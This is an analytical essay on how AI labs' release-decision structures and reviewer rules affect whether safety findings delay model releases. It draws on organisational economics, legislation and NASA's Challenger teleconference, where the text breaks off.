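# How a lab's decision structure affects whether safety checks delay AI releases

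## What a release gate is, and three ways labs decide

AI labs train large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that helps a chemist plan an experiment may also help someone make a weapon, so labs test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Many have also promised in writing to hold back a model whose risks they cannot contain. A release gate is a point before release at which a model must pass a safety review or stay inside the company. Labs usually set the rules for these gates in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveys twelve such policies. Nine contain conditions for halting a deployment, and all twelve provide for some oversight of whether the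 company follows its own rules.

A promise of this kind doesn't specify who will keep it. In some labs, several people have to agree before a model is released. In others, the decision belongs to the founder or to a product division that has already scheduled the launch. These arrangements could plausibly change how often a safety finding delays a release, because someone with authority has to act on the finding. Competition, law and public pressure also affect releases, so any comparison between labs has to account for them.

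### From finished training to release

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives a fair picture of how a lab tests a model before release, though METR does not present this template as an ideal. The lab runs quick, often automated checks each time the effective computing power used in training doubles, after each later round of training, and before new teams get access to the model. By the end of training, staff should have a rough idea of what the model can do, but the lab must still do a full assessment before release.

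Staff test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and compare the results with a capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A model crosses one threshold in METR's template if it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that some developers use thresholds as tripwires, where crossing one means no release or no further development. Others set a series of thresholds, each requiring stronger safeguards than the last. Under that approach, crossing a threshold delays the release only until the safeguards are built, and may not delay it at all if engineers have built them in advance.

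The lab then adds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters inputs and outputs, and limits who gets access. Testers attack these safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal) and with further training meant to remove them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice for companies subject to the EU's AI Act, requires signatories that judged the risks unacceptable to repeat the whole risk assessment after adding safeguards. They must also leave a safety margin, because the tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may find a way past the safeguards. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, and someone has to accept it before the lab releases the model.

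The lab then writes all this up. Under the Code, it must give reasons why the risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and explain how it reached its decision. Public documents of this sort are often called system cards or model cards. Some labs also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

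The safety reviewers use the write-up to recommend that the lab release the model, release it with conditions, or hold it. Someone then makes the decision, and in some companies the board or one of its committees reviews it before or after it takes effect.

A release can stop at several steps along this path, but not at every one. Test results don't stop a release by themselves, since even a tripwire needs a person to apply it. A failed safeguard test is the most natural cause of delay, because it gives engineers something definite to fix. The reviewers can stop a release only if the decision-maker needs their agreement. If their recommendation is only advice, the decision-maker can override it and release the model anyway. The decision-maker can always stop a release. A board can also stop a release if it reviews it beforehand. If the board reviews it afterwards, it can only order a withdrawal,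 which achieves little once people have downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make it work).

Labs often use their newest systems internally first, so a model can be doing consequential work before anyone asks whether to release it. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases.

### Consensus, founder, division

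The main ways of deciding differ in who must approve a release, who can veto it alone, what happens if people disagree, and whom the safety staff report to. An outsider can at least try to find out all four.

| | Consensus-seeking | Founder-centric | Divisional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must say yes | Several people or bodies | One founder or chief executive | The head of the business unit that owns the product |
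| Who can say no alone | Each of them, in practice | The founder or chief executive | The unit head; a central safety unit only if it has a veto |
| What happens if they disagree | No release until they agree | The founder or chief executive decides, with or against the advice | The launch date stands unless someone takes the dispute higher |
| Whom safety staff report to | Someone whose agreement the release needs, or the board | The founder or chief executive, directly or through a deputy | The unit head, or a separate central unit |

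The row on disagreement shows what happens by default when reviewers cannot agree. If two reviewers think a model is ready for a Thursday launch and two do not, a consensus-seeking lab holds it back. A divisional lab probably releases it, unless one of the doubters is willing to appeal to someone above the unit head before Thursday. The decision structure can therefore change the outcome even when the reviewers' opinions are the same. Requiring more people to agree should stop more dangerous models, but it should also hold back more safe ones.

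None of these structures is inherently more cautious than the others. A founder who is worried about a model can stop its release in an afternoon because nobody else has to agree. A group that requires unanimity can approve a release because its members have learned not to object.

Real labs mix the types. A company may require two signatures for a release while its chief executive can appoint and dismiss both signatories. A founder may control a company whose divisions set their own launch dates and hear from the founder only about the largest launches. A lab may seek broad agreement on a new flagship model but leave routine updates to a product team, although an update can change a model's behaviour substantially. Putting a lab in one column of the table is therefore a judgement that may hold for only some of the lab's releases.

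Formal rules can also mislead. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws on a long-standing idea in the study of institutions that organisations adopt committees and procedures because these look legitimate, then carry on much as before. It gives the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years. FINMA used many of those powers but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. An AI lab's safety committee could likewise have a formal veto that it never uses. The best evidence of who actually decides is a past dispute over whether to release a model. An organisation chart is weaker evidence, and a company's own description of its culture is weaker still.

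### When a gate held

A gate held if a lab delayed, narrowed or cancelled a planned release because of a safety finding.

The plan matters because a lab may have scheduled a month of safeguard work from the start. That work could make the model much safer, but it would not delay the release. Evidence of a plan might be an announced date, a commitment to customers or an internal schedule that later became public. The finding might be a test result, an incident or a reviewer's specific objection, and it has to come before the change of plan. A withdrawal after release does not count, however quick, because the model had already passed the gate.

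Release is rarely a yes-or-no decision. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) sets out a grid that pairs kinds of access (a chat window, a programming interface, the ability to train the model further, the downloadable weights) with groups of users (governments and public AI safety institutes, trusted auditors, researchers, the general public). A lab "narrows" a release when a safety finding leads it to allow fewer of these combinations than it had planned. The paper described companies' access decisions at the time as often ad hoc and opaque, so outsiders may not be able to fully reconstruct them.

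The hardest part of the definition to apply is "because", since labs also postpone models that score poorly, cost too much to run or need more chips than the company can spare. These delays look alike from outside, and companies have a reason to present a performance delay as a safety delay because it sounds better. A useful clue is what the lab did with the extra time. New filters, new attempts to break the safeguards or a restricted list of first users point to a safety delay. A jump in benchmark scores points to a performance problem, and a launch soon after new computing capacity arrives points to a shortage of chips. Some delays have two causes, and these are weak evidence for any claim about the effect of a lab's decision structure.

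Outsiders see only some of the cases that meet the definition, and those are probably not representative. They hear about delays that a company chose to announce, and about overrides that angered someone enough to resign, leak or testify. They seldom hear about a team moving an unannounced release date by two weeks because a researcher said the biology filter was not ready. Labs also usually publish no system card for a model they abandon. This bias affects the three structures unequally. Where a release needs wide agreement, people may settle objections early and in private, so outsiders may be unable to tell a lab where colleagues listen to each other's objections from one where nobody objects.

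### A test for whether anyone can say no

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggested a way to examine a lab's account of itself. They ask who in the organisation can stop a system's training or deployment, excluding anyone who can only recommend a stop or request a delay. They compare this to a rocket launch, where the launch team polls every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket without anyone having to win an argument first.

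Under their test, an acceptable answer has four parts. The first is the name of the person who owns the decision, not just a committee or job title. The second is the date the arrangement took effect or will take effect. The third is a number that someone else could measure, such as how many decisions staff challenged and how many changed as a result. The fourth is an example of somebody using the power to stop a release, or testing it while independent observers watched, or else an admission that neither has happened. "Our safety committee reviews every model" has none of these parts. A passing answer might be that a named head of safety has been able to stop any release since March and has reviewed fourteen models, that the lab changed four of those releases after she objected, and that outsiders watched her halt one in a drill.

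The lab in that invented answer has stopped no real release, but it may still be the better-run one. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "a count of stops is not a score", because frequent stops can mean either that reviewers are alert or that the teams upstream keep sending them bad work. They put more weight on how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop anything. Outsiders don't have that figure, so they propose that labs write a record before each consequential decision: who provided the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the lab could still reverse the decision. The lab would add the outcome later, and the record would include the name of anyone who overrode a warning. They want labs to record earlier choices too, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, because they see the release as the last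 of potentially hundreds of decisions.

A founder-centric lab easily meets the demand for a single named owner, since everyone knows who decides. A consensus-seeking lab may struggle because it is built on shared decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that naming one person keeps responsibility from being lost in a committee, and that the record should still show everyone else's part. That seems right, but it means that passing the first part of the test is weak evidence that a lab will hold a model back. Who else can say no is more informative. Rosenbacke and colleagues also concede that the theories they draw on do not establish that their measures would succeed.

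### What the law makes labs write down

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later. Companies may follow the Code of Practice or show by other means that they comply.

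Measure 8.1 of the Code is the closest thing in these texts to a rule about decision structure. Signatories must assign responsibility for severe, large-scale risks across all levels of the organisation, and the Code describes one allocation that will normally satisfy the measure. A board committee or an independent council oversees the process. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or products. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks the arrangements and assures the board that they are adequate. Measure 8.2 adds that management must ensure all these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

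This constrains a divisional lab somewhat, because safety staff who answer only to a product head would not fit that allocation. It still gives the monitoring executive no veto. Another part of the Code lets a company proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but the company chooses who decides this and could choose a founder.

California's SB 53 requires less detail about people, and companies need not name a decision owner. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the internal governance that ensures this happens. A lab that writes a veto into its framework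 is therefore legally bound to honour it, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within thirty days. The law does little to reveal quiet objections. The public report on a model is due when the developer deploys it, so a cancelled model produces none, and the summaries of risks from internal use go to a state office in confidence.

New York's RAISE Act once went further. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states' laws, reports that the version signed in December 2025 required large developers to designate senior compliance personnel and pay for a yearly independent audit. It also barred them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments signed in March 2026 removed all three provisions, along with a section protecting employees who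 report safety concerns. California kept its own protections for such employees.

On responsibility for release decisions, the amended act adds almost nothing to SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's list nearly word for word, though it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each item. Developers must also file a statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator. The statement lists three people who will answer official inquiries and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns five per cent or more of it. That could help the regulator see who controls a lab, but it doesn't show who approved a model. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened. The new office may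 consider further reporting requirements, so New York could still, without new legislation, ask labs who made a release decision.

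## How the number and order of reviewers changes what gets released

A reviewer at a release gate can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval releases a model that the lab should have held, and a false rejection holds one that was safe to release. Adding a second reviewer makes one mistake rarer and the other more common, and which one becomes rarer depends on how the lab combines the two verdicts. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the consequences for investment projects. They assumed that everyone who judges projects sometimes gets them wrong, and asked how these individual errors combine in different organisations.

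*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) gives the simplest form of the model. Projects are either good or bad, and each reviewer is more likely to approve a good one than a bad one. Reviewers tell each other only yes or no, without reasons. In a "hierarchy", two reviewers must approve a project in turn. In a "polyarchy", one approval is enough, and a project that the first reviewer rejects goes to the other. The names fit AI labs awkwardly, because a lab where two equals must both sign counts as a hierarchy, while a lab where the founder decides alone is neither.

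### Two reviewers, then three

Suppose reviewers judge independently, and each approves a safe AI model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. These rates are only an illustration, though researchers have tested this model of review on real firms.

If two reviewers must both approve a model, their approval probabilities multiply. A safe model passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If either reviewer's approval is enough, a model fails only when both reject it, so a safe model passes with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 and an unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

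*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends this to a committee of n members that accepts a project when at least k of them approve. If each member approves with probability p, the chance that exactly j approve is C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. The committee's chance of accepting is the sum of these chances for every j from k to n.

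| Rule | Chance a safe model passes | Chance an unsafe model passes |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Either of two can approve | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Both of two must approve | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Any one of three can approve | 0.999 | 0.657 |
| Two of three must approve | 0.972 | 0.216 |
| All three must approve | 0.729 | 0.027 |

Requiring all three reviewers to approve a release cuts false approvals to less than a tenth of those under a single reviewer, but the lab then holds back more than a quarter of its safe models. Requiring approval from at least two of the three leads to fewer false approvals and fewer safe models held back than using a single reviewer. With the right rule, adding reviewers can therefore reduce both kinds of error, and Sah and Stiglitz argue that only the cost of reviewing stops an organisation from adding reviewers until it makes almost no mistakes.

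### When a stricter rule pays

Suppose two reviewers assess 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe. The strict rule (both must approve) and the loose rule (either can approve) give different results only when the reviewers disagree. They disagree on a safe model with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 162 of the 900, and on an unsafe one with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, or 42 of the 100. The strict rule holds back all 204. The lab loses the benefit of 162 safe releases and avoids the harm of 42 unsafe ones, so the strict rule is better when the harm from an unsafe release is more than 162/42, or about 3.9, times the benefit of a safe one.

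The break-even point depends on how common unsafe models are. If only one model in a hundred is unsafe, the loss has to be about 42 times the gain before a second signature is worth requiring. A lab that has never had a serious accident may conclude that unsafe models are rare and that its second reviewer is a waste of time. That could be true, but the lab could also have avoided accidents because of its reviewers.

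Each further veto is harder to justify. If one model in ten is unsafe, requiring a third approval is worthwhile only if an unsafe release does about 11.6 times as much harm as a safe one does good. For a fourth, the ratio must be about 35. The threshold triples with each added veto because a safe model is three times as likely as an unsafe one to get any given approval, so the models that reach each later reviewer are less likely to be unsafe. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the ratio of harm to good could easily be in the thousands, and several vetoes make sense. For a chatbot that flatters its users too much, a majority vote may be better. A lab that uses the same approval rule for both risks will probably be too strict about one or too lax about the other.

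Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, gives the general rule that a committee should require the smallest number of approvals at which accepting the project has a positive expected value. In the example, a model with two approvals out of three still has about an 8 per cent chance of being unsafe. Whether to release it depends on how large the loss would be if it is unsafe, which the vote count doesn't measure. Simple majority is best only in special cases, such as when reviewers make both errors equally often and accepting every project would break even. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the same models, found that a pure hierarchy or polyarchy is usually suboptimal for the organisations that use it.

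### Who reviews first, and who relies on whom

If three reviewers are equally good, independent and all have a veto, their order doesn't affect which models pass, but reviewing one after another takes less work because the first refusal ends the process. An unsafe model then takes about 1.4 reviews on average and a safe one about 2.7, compared with three for every model in a committee. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) point out that sequential review saves effort but delays the projects that get through, and that a committee that reviews everything at once delays them least. In a lab with a fixed launch date, the last reviewer in a sequence also gets the model when a refusal is most disruptive.

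Reviewers may also behave differently when they know somebody else will check. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in the discussion-paper version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, let each reviewer choose how promising a project must look before approving it. Reviewers in a hierarchy set a lower standard than those in a polyarchy, because a colleague will also examine whatever they approve. This can cancel the benefit of adding a second reviewer. If each of two reviewers relaxes enough to approve 55% of unsafe models instead of 30%, the pair let through about 30%, the same as one careful reviewer.

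In one case that Sah and Stiglitz solved in full, with gains and losses of equal size, the ranking reversed, and the polyarchy earned more than the hierarchy when most projects were bad. Its units set their bar so high that no bad project could pass, while a good project still had two chances to be approved. This result assumes that a strict enough bar stops every bad project. No AI lab can count on that, since a model may have dangerous abilities that the tests don't detect. The milder conclusion, that people rely on the next check, seems much safer to apply to AI labs.

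Sah warns that if technical, marketing and financial specialists can each veto a project, a company may reject too many innovations. He gives the example of photocopying. When the technology became feasible, Xerox was the only office-equipment company that saw a market for it. An AI lab that gives vetoes to its lawyers, security staff and biology experts could make the same kind of mistake, although each may also catch a danger the others would miss.

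### Shared blind spots, overrides and second attempts

Independence is the assumption least likely to hold inside one company, because reviewers there read the same test results and often have similar training. Suppose three reviewers must all approve a release, and half the time they share a single judgement, perhaps because they all rely on one evaluation. If they judge separately the other half, the chance that they approve an unsafe model is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027, or about 0.16. That is about six times the chance with three independent reviewers, and higher than the chance with two independent reviewers. A lab would get more protection from a second reviewer who runs different tests than from a third who reads the same report.

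An occasional override does similar damage. Suppose a chief executive who would approve 0.3 of unsafe models ignores this three-person panel one time in five. The share of unsafe models released rises from 0.027 to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 0.08. Nearly three quarters of those releases come from decisions in which the chief executive ignored the panel. If the chief executive released every model in those cases, the share would be about 0.22. A chief executive who can only block releases lowers the share, acting as a fourth veto.

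Sah and Stiglitz also assume that nobody reviews the same project twice, but product teams have good reason to try again after a refusal. Suppose a team submits an unsafe model five times to a gate where both of two reviewers must approve. If each review is independent, the chance that the model eventually passes is 1 − 0.91^5, or about 0.38, compared with 0.09 for a single attempt. Assuming independence is pessimistic, because reviewers who remember why they refused a model will look for the same problem again. The lab can make a second attempt a real test by recording the reason for a refusal and requiring the team to show that it has fixed that specific fault. Otherwise, the team can wait for a new reviewer or a luckier set of results, and every attempt adds to the chance that the unsafe model passes.

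### Consensus to release and consensus to stop

These figures depend on what happens when reviewers disagree. "We decide by consensus" could mean that a lab releases a model only if everyone approves, or that it stops a release only if everyone objects. With two reviewers, the first rule gives the strict release rates of 0.81 for safe models and 0.09 for unsafe ones, while the second gives 0.99 and 0.51. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally in their discussion paper that an organisation that rejects a project only when all its reviewers veto it selects exactly the same projects as one in which any single reviewer can accept.

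The default also determines whether adding reviewers strengthens or weakens a safety check. If all reviewers must agree to a release, going from one reviewer to three cuts the unsafe approval rate from 0.3 to 0.027. If all must agree to stop a release, the same change raises the rate to 0.657, because three people must be persuaded instead of one.

Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, managers expected engineers who opposed the launch to prove that it was unsafe, instead of requiring proof that it was safe. A fixed release date can have the same effect, because a reviewer who is ill, overworked or still running tests is then counted as approving. Sah and Stiglitz note that for a veto to work, the person who refuses a project has to tell everyone else who might go ahead with it. An objection won't stop a release if the release team never opens the document that contains it.

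### Doubts that nobody voices

The model assumes that reviewers report what they think. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis drew on American foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion to argue that close-knit groups under pressure can come to value agreement more than a sound decision. Members keep their doubts to themselves, take others' silence for agreement and pressure anyone who dissents. This is an obvious danger for a lab that seeks consensus, since its staff may take pride in getting on well.

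Silence can also begin lower down. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) define the term as employees' widespread withholding of information about possible problems. They trace it to managers who fear bad news and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of the same work, they argue that silence is more likely where top managers make most decisions, where there are few channels for raising concerns and where many levels separate the top from the bottom. Managers may then mistake the silence for agreement.

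Morrison and Milliken's evidence that silence is common is only suggestive. In a survey of 845 line managers, only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. In their own interviews with working business students, 85 per cent had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* reports the same percentage from a 2003 study of 40 full-time employees, probably based on the same interviews. Nearly anyone with a few years' experience could recall one such occasion, so the figure is little help in estimating how often a safety reviewer would stay quiet about a dangerous model.

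Even moderate silence would matter a great deal, though. If each of the three reviewers who must all approve said yes half the time when they doubted a model, a reviewer's chance of approving an unsafe model would rise from 0.3 to 0.65, and the panel's from 0.027 to about 0.27. The panel would be hardly better than one honest reviewer, but its unanimous approval would look much more reassuring. People withhold doubts more often both in close-knit groups and under dominant leaders, so the risk of silence is no clear reason to prefer a consensus-seeking lab to a founder-centric one. It is a reason to ask reviewers for written verdicts before they hear what the chief executive or their colleagues think.

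### Why a division may choose the looser rule

Sah and Stiglitz leave incentives aside to show that organisations can fail even when everyone wants the same thing, but people in a divisional lab may want different things. The business historian Alfred Chandler described in *Strategy and Structure* (1962) how large American companies such as DuPont and General Motors gave each product line its own division. Division heads ran daily operations, while headquarters made long-term plans and allocated money. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) that this arrangement works well because headquarters can compare divisions by their profits, audit them and move money to the best uses.

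Profit is a good measure of a division when the consequences of its decisions show up in its own accounts. The gains from a successful launch appear there within months. But a rare, severe accident may never happen while the current head is in charge, and if it does, the harm falls on the whole company and on people outside it.

Suppose the company's loss from an unsafe release is ten times its gain from a safe one. That is well above the earlier break-even ratio of 3.9, so the company should require both reviewers to approve. A division that keeps the whole gain but bears only a quarter of the loss faces a ratio of 2.5, and does better if either reviewer's approval is enough. The division head can therefore prefer the looser rule without misjudging any model or caring less about safety than anyone else. Headquarters could correct this through the auditing role that Williamson describes,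 by giving a central safety unit a veto. If the unit can only advise, the division can still choose the looser rule.

The whole company has the same problem on a larger scale, because it doesn't bear all the harm an unsafe model does to the public. A central veto aligns the decision with the company's interests, but those may still differ from the public's.

### Strict gates in a world with several labs

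Sah and Stiglitz's "polyarchy of hierarchies" extends the analysis from one lab to several organisations. Each has a strict internal process, and a project goes ahead if any one of them accepts it. Sah and Stiglitz compare this loosely to a market economy. With m organisations that each need n approvals, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − (1 − p^n)^m.

Suppose five labs can each build a model with the same dangerous ability, and each requires two independent approvals. The chance that at least one lab releases its model is about 0.38, the same as for one lab with five attempts. If each lab required three approvals, the chance would be about 0.13, still above the 0.09 for a single lab with two reviewers. Every lab would need to require four approvals to bring the chance below 0.09. Together, the five labs would also release nearly every safe model, which is the main advantage of a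 market when mistakes do little harm.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls the general problem the unilateralist's curse. When each of several parties can take an action alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. In the paper's model, nobody is selfish or biased, and each party's estimate of the action's value is right on average but contains random error. If the action's harm equals the typical size of that error, one party acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one does so is about half.

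The curse also works in reverse. When any one party can block an action, the most pessimistic party decides, and the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the UN Security Council as an example. Both problems could affect AI at once if many vetoes within labs hold back safe models while the industry still releases dangerous ones.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The parties can pool their information, although the information may be dangerous and people who share it may still disagree. Each party can demand better evidence before acting, and the more parties there are, the better that evidence should be. They can also defer to a vote, an existing institution or one arbitrary member of the group. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different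 sources) until a conference the following year had discussed its safety. Each remedy requires most of the parties to take part, so a single lab cannot remove the unilateralist's curse by making its own release checks stricter.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that unilateral action has usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues respond to the objection that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good. The objection is strongest when people can correct their mistakes, and much weaker once anyone can download a dangerous model's weights.

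Fear of other labs can further weaken safety reviews. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes "benevolent preemption", in which a lab believes its rivals are less careful and hurries to beat them for the sake of safety. The paper attributes this reasoning to leaders of major AI labs. If several of them reason this way at once, each will see a delay at their own lab as a risk to the world and give reviewers' objections less weight.

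Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the speed of research, a related problem, rather than the decision to release. In an illustrative calibration, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule would extend this to 69 months. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly. These results depend on assumed inputs, so their direction is more useful than their size. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

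A strict gate at one lab can still help if that lab is ahead, because holding its model back delays the danger until a rival catches up and gives others time to prepare. Common standards would also help if they led labs to the same verdict more often. If the five labs in the example shared one verdict half the time, the chance of an unsafe release would fall from 0.38 to about 0.23. Shared judgement lowers the risk across the industry because any one lab can release an unsafe model. Inside a lab, where any one reviewer can block a release, it weakens the gate.

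### What to expect from each structure

Counting how often a gate stopped a model is also a flawed test of these ideas, because a strict gate may have few models to stop. Sah and Stiglitz point out that an organisation's structure affects which projects people propose, since nobody wants to work on something that will probably fail review. Teams facing a strict gate may therefore fix problems beforehand or abandon their riskiest plans.

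A lab that requires consensus to release a model will probably delay or narrow releases more often than labs with other decision structures. It should release the fewest unsafe models, but also hold back the largest number of safe ones and take longer to decide on both. When it does release an unsafe model, its reviewers will probably appear to have agreed, either because they all relied on the same test or because some kept their doubts to themselves. If the lab instead requires consensus to stop a release, the prediction reverses, and adding reviewers will make releases harder to stop.

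The quality of release decisions should vary most in founder-centric labs. Sah argues that concentrating authority makes results more volatile, even if it leaves the average unchanged. One founder may stop a release that a committee would have approved, and another may override a panel that was right. A lab's decisions may also change abruptly when its founder's views change. The founder's power to appoint the reviewers adds to this variation. Sah and Stiglitz found that when one person chooses both their own successor and their subordinate's, the organisation is more likely to end up with two competent people or two incompetent ones. The better a founder's judgement, the more likely their appointed panel may be to catch the founder's mistakes rather than repeat them.

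A divisional lab is likely to hold back releases least often when its safety staff report to the head of the unit launching the product, because that unit keeps most of the gain from a launch but bears only part of the loss from an accident. If a central safety unit must approve each launch, the lab will probably come close to the strict two-reviewer rule. If the central unit only advises, it will probably make little difference. The lab's most likely failure is to release a harmful routine update that nobody outside the division reviewed.

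## NASA: Challenger, Columbia and the uncrewed return of Starliner

NASA decides before each crewed flight whether the vehicle is ready. After its worst failures, investigators questioned the people involved and published much of what they said, so outsiders know far more about these decisions than about any AI lab's. The cases from 1986, 2003 and 2024 also span a reform meant to make safety reviewers more independent, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison.

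### Four levels of approval

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes the shuttle's flight readiness review, which worked from the bottom up. Contractors, at Level IV, certified in writing that their parts of the vehicle were ready. NASA project managers at Level III reviewed those certificates and added their own endorsement for the programme manager at Level II in Houston. About two weeks before launch, the head of spaceflight at NASA headquarters chaired the Level I review. A mission management team took over 48 hours before launch, and officials encouraged people to report new concerns at any point in the process.

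On paper this was a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense. But each level relied on the one below for its information, and managers at the top learned very little about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Since December 1982 NASA had listed them as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. After a flight in 1985 damaged a secondary seal, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row. Managers at Levels I and II did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy's project also did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it filed none of the anomaly reports that would have alerted Level II. The paperwork certifying Challenger for its last flight was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring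 problem.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Challenger was due to launch on the morning of 28 January, and forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The forecast alarmed engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters. Cold rubber is stiffer, and a stiff O-ring takes longer to seal the joint when the rocket ignites. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing the joint with a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

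Their best evidence came from a launch in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Engineers who inspected the boosters afterwards found jet-black grease between the seals, a sign that hot gas had passed the first seal. The grease covered 80 degrees of the joint's circumference in one booster and 110 in the other. But a smaller amount of gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly thought the difference showed that cold mattered. When someone on the call asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get better data on how well cold rubber springs back.

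Thiokol's engineers in Utah presented all this by telephone at about 8:45 that evening to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and said NASA might have to wait until April to meet a 53°F limit. He told the Rogers Commission that the rule in force at the time set the limit at an air temperature of 31°F.

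Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for about thirty. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative in Florida, testified to the Rogers Commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, which Mulloy denied. In Utah, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch again, using sketches and photographs, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Boisjoly said that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said that they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided to recommend the launch without polling the engineers. They reasoned that an O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second seal would hold if the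 first did not.

When the call resumed at about 11 pm, Thiokol's Joseph Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald kept arguing for a delay with the NASA managers beside him in Florida, but Hardy, listening in Alabama, had taken one of McDonald's earlier remarks as support for the launch.

Lund later told the Commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that evening it had to prove that they weren't, and it couldn't. Boisjoly described the same reversal. The reversal was decisive because the data were too limited to show whether the boosters were ready. Under the usual burden of proof, that lack of data would have been a reason to wait.

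Hardy's promise not to overrule Thiokol in practice gave the company a veto. It also meant that anyone at NASA who wanted to launch had to change Thiokol's mind, and NASA was one of Thiokol's major customers. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate that customer.

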